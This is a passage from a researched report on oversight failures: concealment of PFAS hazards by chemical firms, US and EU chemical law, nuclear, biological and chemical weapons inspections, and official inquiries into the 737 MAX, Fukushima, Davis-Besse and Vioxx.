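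Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community. That is probably too strong, since 3M's medical director published a paper in 1980 on fluorine compounds in workers' blood, and studies of liver damage in animals appeared during that decade. Elsewhere they estimate the industry's lead at 21 years or more. The document collection is also small, and it came from a lawyer who was suing one of the firms. Even so, *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a later review, agrees that company files held findings of harm in several animal species while outsiders had few publications to consult before 2000.

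In 1976, academic researchers reported a fluorine compound in ordinary people's blood. They suspected it came from products such as Scotchgard, but needed the manufacturers to confirm it. 3M's own researchers found such chemicals in fish that same decade. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* calls it remarkable that the companies' early discoveries led them to so little further investigation.

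EPA (2004) accused DuPont of withholding risk information from June 1981 to March 2001, the month Bilott sent the agency his file. CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), a press release from the Environmental Working Group, credits the group's petition with alerting the agency. Either way, the information came from people outside both the company and the regulator.

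EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It was the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history, and DuPont did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The law allowed fines of $25,000 a day for each violation, rising to $27,500 from 1997, so a single violation lasting the whole period could have cost DuPont about $180 million. The entire settlement equaled about six days of DuPont's revenue from C8, which was then about $1 billion a year.

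By 2017, private injury lawsuits involving more than 3,500 people had cost the company $670.7 million, about 40 times the government settlement. The threat of such lawsuits ought to deter concealment, but it also gives a company a reason to keep its files secret. These claims also came more than thirty years after the warnings.

### A law that put the burden on the regulator

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 rarely required companies to look for hazards, and it let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market untested. The EPA could order tests on one of these chemicals only after showing that existing data were inadequate, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in large quantities.

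In *Chemical Regulation*, testimony from Congress's audit office, Stephenson (2009) reported that a rule requiring tests took two to ten years to complete. In three decades, the EPA had issued such rules for only about 200 chemicals and had restricted only five existing chemicals. About 85 per cent of the notices for new chemicals included no health or safety data, so the agency estimated the dangers of those chemicals by comparing them with others of similar structure.

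The act also gave companies a reason not to study their chemicals, since they had to report only the hazards they found. 3M and DuPont did run studies, which is why there is an archive. For thousands of other chemicals, companies may have had no findings to conceal because nobody had checked for hazards.

Asbestos seemed like an easy case for regulators because scientists broadly agreed by the 1960s that it caused cancer. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, and in 1989 it banned almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives, depending on how one values future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life.

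Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban for lack of "substantial evidence". The judges objected that the EPA had based many of its estimates on a method it disclosed only after the public hearings had closed. It had also compared a total ban with doing nothing, although the law required it to choose the least burdensome rule that would work. The agency never again tried to ban an existing chemical under the original act.

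Rothschild (2023) read the EPA's internal papers for *Unreasonable Risk* and disagrees with the many people who concluded that no regulator could have met the act's demands. The agency had fought for years with the White House budget office over whether asbestos was a matter for the EPA or for the workplace safety regulator. It had also refused to put numbers on many of a ban's health benefits, though it had the information to do so. Rothschild thinks a full count would have justified the ban.

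She is persuasive about asbestos, on which the EPA had more than a hundred studies. But the older view still has force for other chemicals. The EPA needed ten years and 45,000 pages for asbestos, the best-understood poison in the country, and could not have done the same for thousands of chemicals it knew almost nothing about.

### Data before sale in Europe

In 2007, an EU law called REACH shifted the burden of proof to companies. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards, with more tests required at higher volumes. A company that doesn't supply the data is not allowed to sell the chemical. Companies got extra time to register chemicals already in use, in some cases until 2018.

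Many of the files have been poor. German government scientists reviewed the registrations for chemicals sold in the largest volumes, over 1,000 tonnes a year, and reported in 2018 that roughly a third clearly lacked at least one required piece of evidence. Companies had often skipped a test by arguing that it was unnecessary or by borrowing results from a similar chemical, without properly justifying either. The European agency found important gaps in about seven in ten of the files it examined closely that year, though it had picked many of them because it suspected gaps.

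The law originally required the agency to check only 5 per cent of registrations, and the EU raised this to 20 per cent in 2020. As with the audit reports in Gujarat, it is easy to fill in a file badly when nobody expects it to be checked. Incomplete files are still more useful than the American system's missing ones, and because companies had to submit them, outside scientists could find the gaps.

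More data did not guarantee faster action. The EU's general ban on C8 took effect in 2020, five years after the main American manufacturers had agreed to stop using it. Teflon itself is exempt from registration because it is a polymer.

### The American reform of 2016

Congress rewrote the 1976 act in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone makes it, and can order tests without first writing a rule. It must also review existing chemicals by set deadlines. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and told the agency to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. In exchange, chemical companies gained more protection from state laws, which by then numbered over 1,100.

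Rothschild thinks this was a bad trade because it removed the weighing of costs and benefits, which she thinks was not why the asbestos ban failed, and did not fix the agency's weak evidence. A September 2026 ruling supports her view. The same appeals court struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The National Law Review's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (2026) reports that the judges again found no substantial evidence, and said the agency should have judged each use of the chemical separately and accounted for workers' protective equipment.

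The judges had some reason to doubt the EPA's limit for short exposures, 16 parts per million, which was based on one study of twelve people, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. The workplace regulator allows 125 parts per million, although that limit dates from 1997. But the court also held that the act does not authorise a precautionary approach, so the EPA still has to produce strong evidence of harm before it can restrict an old chemical. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) predicts that the ruling will disrupt chemicals regulation as much as the asbestos decision did, unless a higher court reverses it or other courts reject it.

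A narrower asbestos ban, issued by the EPA in 2024, has survived for now. It prohibits several uses of the last type of asbestos still imported. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges on 19 November 2026 because neither the industry nor the unions and health groups had proved that the rule injured them, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026). The court did not decide whether the rule was lawful.

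The EPA is also short of staff and time. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency was falling further behind its deadlines and was under a court order to finish ten risk evaluations by the end of the year. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation* (2026), a former head of the EPA's chemicals office told senators in March that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year. At the same hearing, an industry witness complained that the EPA restricts even biodegradable chemicals that it lists elsewhere as safer choices.

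Senate Republicans have drafted a bill to speed up approvals of new chemicals. The EPA currently must find that a new chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, and the bill would change this to "is not likely to present" one (The New Lede, *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*). The EPA has also delayed, until about the start of 2027, a rule requiring manufacturers to report what they know about the PFAS they have sold. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the date forward (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

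### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Governments can hide more than companies can, and they control the borders inspectors must cross. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often proposed as a model for an international AI agency, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its reactor fuel. Before 1991, inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, counted the fuel and found it all there.

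During the 1980s Iraq was also building machines to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. The agency could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but had never used this power to look for a hidden programme. It also had no intelligence service of its own to suggest where to look. Inspectors would have found nothing by visiting the same storerooms more often, because no fuel was missing from them.

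After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and a defector told American officials about the enrichment machines. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired into the air as inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. That September another team in Baghdad found papers on bomb design and spent four days in a car park because Iraq would not let them leave with the documents. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had planned to seize the inspected reactor fuel and make a weapon from it.

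The nuclear agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it declares not only its nuclear material but also activities such as uranium mining, research and the manufacture of equipment like centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, with two hours' notice if they are already there and 24 hours' notice otherwise. They can also visit other places to resolve doubts, and they can take swabs, which can reveal specks of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone.

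Each country chooses whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have brought it into force, but North Korea has never accepted it, and Iran has twice stopped applying it. The protocol therefore helps most with countries willing to show they have nothing to hide, though a country's refusal is at least a warning sign.

Inspectors with wide access can also clear a country of suspicion. They returned to Iraq in late 2002, and in March 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American government insisted that Iraq had one and invaded. Its own search teams later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

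### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that made vaccines but also developed weapons. At its height, the whole Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

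In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but several Western scientists found the official story plausible after Soviet doctors presented their cases. One of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, led a team to the city in 1992 once Russia allowed it. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been, which outsiders could have done earlier if they had been let in. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

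Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States could not demand an inspection, so they pressed the Soviet leadership for visits. When their experts toured four institutes in January 1991, their hosts kept them out of some rooms and gave unlikely explanations for others. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped to manage that deception, and he described it after moving to the United States in 1992. The main military laboratories have never opened to foreign inspectors.

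Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The objection has some basis, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. But the American and British visitors in 1991 left more suspicious than they had arrived, which suggests that even a badly obstructed visit can be informative.

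### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states must declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. The OPCW also routinely visits civilian chemical plants. By July 2023, member states had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. No other treaty has eliminated so many declared weapons under inspection.

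Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, but less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, had described it publicly in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Russia arrested him. The convention's list of controlled chemicals did not include Novichok agents until 2020.

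Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026) reports that all the declared chemicals removed from the country were later destroyed. But inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not account for, and government forces used sarin again in 2017. President Assad's government denied everything. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which did little to change its behaviour.

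After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Assad had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more. The OPCW's head said the finds confirmed that the old government had withheld information, according to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*, and inspectors also recovered thousands of pages of documents.

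Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria destroyed 42 bombs from its chemical stockpile in August 2026, the first such destruction since 2014. According to Defence24, the bombs were empty casings. Nineteen of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration were still open.

The record in Syria is therefore mixed. Inspections removed a large stock from a country at war, and the inspectors recognised early that the declaration was incomplete, but in practice they had no way to act on it. The rules allow any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another country, which has no right to refuse, but no government has done so in almost thirty years. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, inviting a demand in return, or clearing a guilty country if the inspectors find nothing.

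### Access, burden of proof and whistleblowers

| Arrangement | Where the overseer could look | Who had to prove what | What exposed the concealment or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976–2016 | Mainly at what firms reported | The EPA, that a chemical was dangerous | A farmer's lawsuit |
| REACH | Company data, with power to demand more | The company, that it could use the chemical safely | Government scientists' reviews |
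| Nuclear inspections before 1991 | Declared sites | The state, that no declared material was missing | A lost war and a defector |
| UN inspections of Iraq after 1991 | Anywhere | Iraq, that it had disarmed | Searches, defectors and seized papers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nowhere | The accuser, before the Security Council | Defectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared sites, others by challenge | The state, that its declaration was complete | Samples, then the fall of a government |

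Wide access helped when inspectors used it, most clearly in Iraq after 1991, but it took a military defeat to obtain that access. The unused challenge inspections show that a right of entry achieves little if invoking it always starts a diplomatic dispute. Routine rights, such as the Additional Protocol's short-notice visits, avoid some of these disputes because requesting a visit does not imply an accusation.

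Moving the burden of proof to the overseen party is risky, and it is reasonable only when honest evidence would be enough to meet that burden. It works tolerably well for chemicals, because a company can run a test and submit the result. But Iraq had to prove that it no longer had weapons, and it had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without witnesses or proper records. Its failure to account for them looked like guilt and helped to justify a war over weapons that no longer existed.

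Insiders supplied much of the decisive information about the weapons programmes, but overseers can't count on them. If 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme for the 15 years before Pasechnik left, that is 450,000 person-years without a full account reaching the West. By the arithmetic used earlier for meltdowns, the rate of defections like his could not plausibly have exceeded one per 150,000 person-years. Most of those people knew only their own part of the work, and few could travel. Employees in a free country face lower risks, yet the DuPont papers came out through a court order. At 3M, an environmental scientist named Richard Purdy resigned in 1999 over the company's handling of PFOS and sent the EPA a copy of his letter, but by then the company had been selling Scotchgard for more than forty years.

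## Official inquiries into accidents under regulation

Company archives show what a firm knew but seldom explain why its regulator did not do more. Official inquiries can, because a parliament or an inspector general can demand the regulator's files and question its staff. Four failures led to unusually thorough inquiries: the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, the meltdowns at Fukushima, a corroded reactor lid in Ohio and the painkiller Vioxx. In each case, a regulator with legal powers was already overseeing the product or plant.

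### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two flights. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

Boeing had done much of the certification itself. American law lets the FAA delegate this work, and most other countries' regulators delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who stay on its payroll but act for the FAA when checking whether a design meets the rules. The FAA is supposed to review new and safety-critical features itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design,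 Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks in 2013, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. These included the plans covering MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, so a single broken sensor could trigger it. Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In March 2016 its managers approved a more powerful version that also worked at low speed, and nobody repeated the analysis of what would happen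 if it failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the certification documents had not been updated to reflect these changes.

Boeing counted on pilots to deal with any malfunction. Federal guidance assumes a pilot will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, and he described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, and at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

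Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required existing 737 pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Counting Southwest's options and firm orders, this could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it omit MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved this request did not know about the redesign. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a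 jury acquitted the only one tried.

Before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had the power to stop the design but did not know what was wrong with it. In December 2018, after that crash, the agency's own analysis suggested that MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. If 15 crashes came at a steady average rate over an assumed lifetime of 30 years, the chance of at least one in any five months would be about 19 per cent. The real chance was probably lower while the fleet was small, but the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

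The inquiries largely agree on these facts but disagree about delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had captured it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that delegating a large share of the work does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. It blamed the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and a shortage of experienced engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing. In 2021, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was poorly suited to new technology in an old design. The MAX was derived from a 1967 aircraft, and the rules allowed Boeing to skip assessing parts that its changes did not affect. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing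 did not flag MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

On MCAS, the international team's view fits the evidence better. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, so heavy delegation alone can't explain why this model crashed. The evidence of capture is stronger elsewhere. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey reported in 2020, 56 per cent of the agency's certification staff thought outside influence was affecting safety. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

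In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changed designs.

### The door panel and the return of certification work

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX at nearly 15,000 feet above Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the panel for a repair and had not put back its four bolts. Boeing required a record whenever workers removed a part, but nobody made one. Without that record, nobody did a quality inspection when workers closed the panel (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*).

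This time the regulator could have seen the warning signs, since Boeing had repeatedly broken its own rules on removing parts. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* names the FAA's ineffective inspections and audit planning as a contributing cause, because the agency did not recognise the pattern and make Boeing correct it. The board made 19 new recommendations, including that the FAA keep inspection records for more than five years and let its inspectors see them. Boeing's voluntary system for managing safety risks was only two years old and had no formal FAA oversight, according to AVweb's *NTSB Door-Plug Hearing Lambastes Boeing, FAA*.

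In the weeks after the accident, FAA auditors recorded 23 examples of Boeing employees failing to follow processes or lacking proficiency. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) cites these as signs of poor training. They also suggest that the problems were not hard to find once auditors looked for them.

The FAA has since returned some certification work to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which FAA (2025) said would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly. FAA (2026) reported that over eight months production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and in July 2026 the agency let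 Boeing issue them for all its new MAX and 787 aircraft.

Having Boeing and the FAA take turns was a sensible test, because the same factories built the aircraft in both kinds of week. But Boeing knew whose week it was and how much depended on the results, whereas Gujarat's auditors could not predict a back-check. The FAA also gave no figures in its announcement. The test concerned workmanship, since these certificates cover individual aircraft and not the design, as Airways notes. The results therefore don't show whether Boeing's staff would report another design problem like MCAS.

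### Fukushima and Onagawa

The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high, and the plant's main reactors stood only 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled the backup power for their cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012.

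In 2002 a Japanese government panel estimated a 20 per cent chance that an earthquake would cause a large tsunami somewhere along the coast of north-eastern Japan within 30 years. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, used the panel's work to calculate that a tsunami there could reach up to 15.7 metres. The company asked an engineering society to study the method instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami struck the plant and caused the disaster.

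The commission found that since 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk. It had asked plant owners to reassess their earthquake and tsunami defences but set no firm deadline, and TEPCO privately planned to finish in 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, US plants took precautions against a total loss of power. American officials told the agency about these precautions, but it did not pass the information on to Japan's power companies.

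The Fukushima commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. It used the term "regulatory capture" and attributed the capture partly to the regulator's lack of expertise. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the power companies lobbied against new safety rules because they feared lawsuits and lost output. This case comes closer than the 737 MAX to Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, although the regulator, like the AEC, also had a bad mandate. In 2012, Japan replaced it with a regulator outside that ministry.

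The Onagawa plant had the same regulator but a different owner, and it was nearer the epicentre. The wave there was about 13 metres high. The plant stood at 14.8 metres, but the earthquake lowered the ground by about one metre, leaving a margin of less than a metre. One of the plant's five outside power lines kept working. Some water got into a basement, but all three reactors shut down safely. Several hundred people who had lost their homes sheltered in the plant's gymnasium.

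The company itself decided how high to build the Onagawa plant. When it planned the plant around 1970, it expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres, but Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who knew of a great tsunami in 869, argued for building nearly 15 metres above the sea. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to reach firmer rock and partly to make pumping seawater easier.

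The comparison shows that a cautious owner could protect a plant under a weak regulator, but leaving the decision to each company meant that safety depended on who happened to make it. Events at a third plant suggest that outside pressure could improve safety. In 2007 the local government of Ibaraki published a higher estimate of the tsunami that might strike the Tokai No. 2 plant, and the owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The wave in 2011 was higher than the old wall but lower than the new one. Water came through an unfinished section and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

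It is less certain that an order from the regulator would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2002 estimate would probably not have stopped the tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required the company to waterproof its equipment.

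### Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors at one American nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to check their own tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down sooner, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February.

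When workers repaired the tubes that March, they found a hole in the lid. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water, and it was not designed to do so. The NRC later estimated a 0.6 per cent chance that the reactor would have suffered core damage in the year before the discovery. That is 20 times the yearly meltdown risk the agency had assumed for an ordinary reactor in the 1980s.

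Warning signs had appeared for years. Rust clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors so badly that staff changed them every day or two instead of monthly. A photograph from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down from the lid, and at least one NRC inspector had access to it. In September 2002, the NRC's own task force reported that FirstEnergy had neglected safety and that the agency had failed to connect the information it already had. FirstEnergy had also led the NRC to believe that earlier inspections of the lid were more thorough than they were. The company paid a record NRC fine of $5.45 million, and later $28 million to avoid prosecution.

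The NRC's inspector general investigated the decision to wait and concluded in December 2002 that the wish to spare the owner expense had heavily influenced it. In his view, the agency had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would act, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman rejected this and said the staff had made a sound technical judgement on the evidence they had.

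The postponement probably mattered less than its fame suggests. It lasted 47 days, while the corrosion had been under way for at least four years. The NRC had asked about cracks in the tubes, and few people expected to find a hole in the lid. The signs missed in the previous years are better evidence of failed oversight, because they gave the agency several chances to find the damage while it was still small.

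### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood clots. Each year, 1.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx had one of these problems, compared with 0.78 per cent of those on a placebo.

Trials before approval were too small to reveal a difference of that size. If the yearly rates in two equal groups are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the number of patient-years needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold is roughly

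7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

With the rates above, this comes to about 3,400 patient-years per group, close to the size of the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal. Before approval, about 3,600 arthritis patients had taken Vioxx, only 800 of them for a year or longer, which suggests a total below 2,000 patient-years. Many of the comparison patients were taking other painkillers instead of a placebo.

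The FDA had a warning well before 2004. In 2000 Merck sent it the results of a trial that compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against four on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The numbers were small, so chance could explain some of the gap, but the FDA had good reason to want a proper test.

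Before 2007 the FDA had little power to require a new trial of a drug already on sale, and it had to negotiate the wording of warnings with the manufacturer. The label did not include the heart data until April 2002. The agency could have begun proceedings to withdraw the drug, but it would have had to make the case against a product it had approved.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, studied the records of 1.4 million members of a health plan and found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. He told a Senate committee in November 2004 that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. The group that gave him legal advice said FDA managers had contacted it anonymously to discredit him. In 2005 he and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between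 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That figure is rough because it applies risks from a few studies to everyone who took the drug, but even a fraction of it would be one of the largest harms any approved medicine has caused.

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, concluded that the FDA had too little money and authority to monitor drugs after approval, and that its drug safety staff had too little standing compared with the staff who approved drugs. A year later Congress let the agency require new trials and label changes.

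### How far to trust an inquiry

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and when. They are much weaker at showing which of the faults they uncover caused the disaster, because they study only failures. How strongly a fault points to disaster depends on the ratio

P(fault | disaster) / P(fault | no disaster)

We can learn something from an accident inquiry about how common a practice is where accidents happen, but almost nothing about how common it is where they don't. Heavy delegation was normal among American aircraft manufacturers, so it would be present about as often without a crash as with one. Finding it behind a crash is therefore weak evidence that it was to blame. Onagawa, a nuclear plant that withstood the same tsunami as Fukushima, is valuable because it provides part of the missing comparison. It is only one plant, though, and few inquiries look for such comparisons.

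The same problem affects warnings. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 serious-looking warnings over ten years and ten of them come true (invented numbers). Each of the ten inquiries would find that the regulator had ignored a clear warning, and none would count the 990 that came to nothing. Of the 69 reactors of the same general type that the NRC was overseeing, only Davis-Besse had a hole like that one.

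Knowing the outcome also makes a warning seem clearer than it was. Japanese courts have struggled to judge how clear a warning the tsunami estimates gave TEPCO. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the estimates. In 2025 a higher court considered much the same documents and overturned the judgment because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the wave.

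Who commissions an inquiry affects whom it blames. The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, limited it mainly to the certification of the flight controls, and gave it a few months. The team's recommendations mostly concern procedures, guidance and staffing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure set its own terms. Its majority staff named individuals and accused the FAA of capture, but they examined delegation only at Boeing, not at manufacturers whose new aircraft had not crashed. The NRC's task force criticised failures to notice information, while the agency's more independent inspector general questioned its motives. After Vioxx, Merck's board hired a former judge to investigate, and in 2006 he cleared the company's managers of wrongdoing. The FDA requested a study from the Institute of Medicine, which recommended giving the agency more money and power.

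These conclusions can still be right even if they suited the sponsor. But it is safer to rely on findings that went against the sponsor's interest, such as the FAA-chartered team's criticism of the FAA, or on facts that inquiries with different sponsors both accepted.

### What the four cases share

| | 737 MAX | Fukushima | Davis-Besse | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a warning | Boeing's test pilot and engineers | A government panel and TEPCO | Plant staff | Merck, from its trial in 2000 |
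| Did the regulator have it? | Not before the first crash | Mostly | In part | Yes |
| Could the regulator have acted? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with weak powers |
| Did the firm mislead the regulator or withhold evidence? | Yes | Yes, one estimate for about three years | Yes | Disputed |
| Did the firm's own staff certify the product for the regulator? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did an official inquiry find capture? | One did | Yes | No, but one found that the owner's costs had influenced the NRC | No |

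Delegated certification appears in only one of the four cases, so abolishing it would not have prevented the others. Official inquiries found regulatory capture in two cases, though the inquiries into one of those disagree. A shortage of expertise contributed to the failures of the FAA and the Japanese agency, but specialists at the NRC and the FDA recognised the danger, and their managers did not follow their advice. Concealment was important in the Boeing case, but the FDA had the crucial Vioxx data four years before the drug came off the market.

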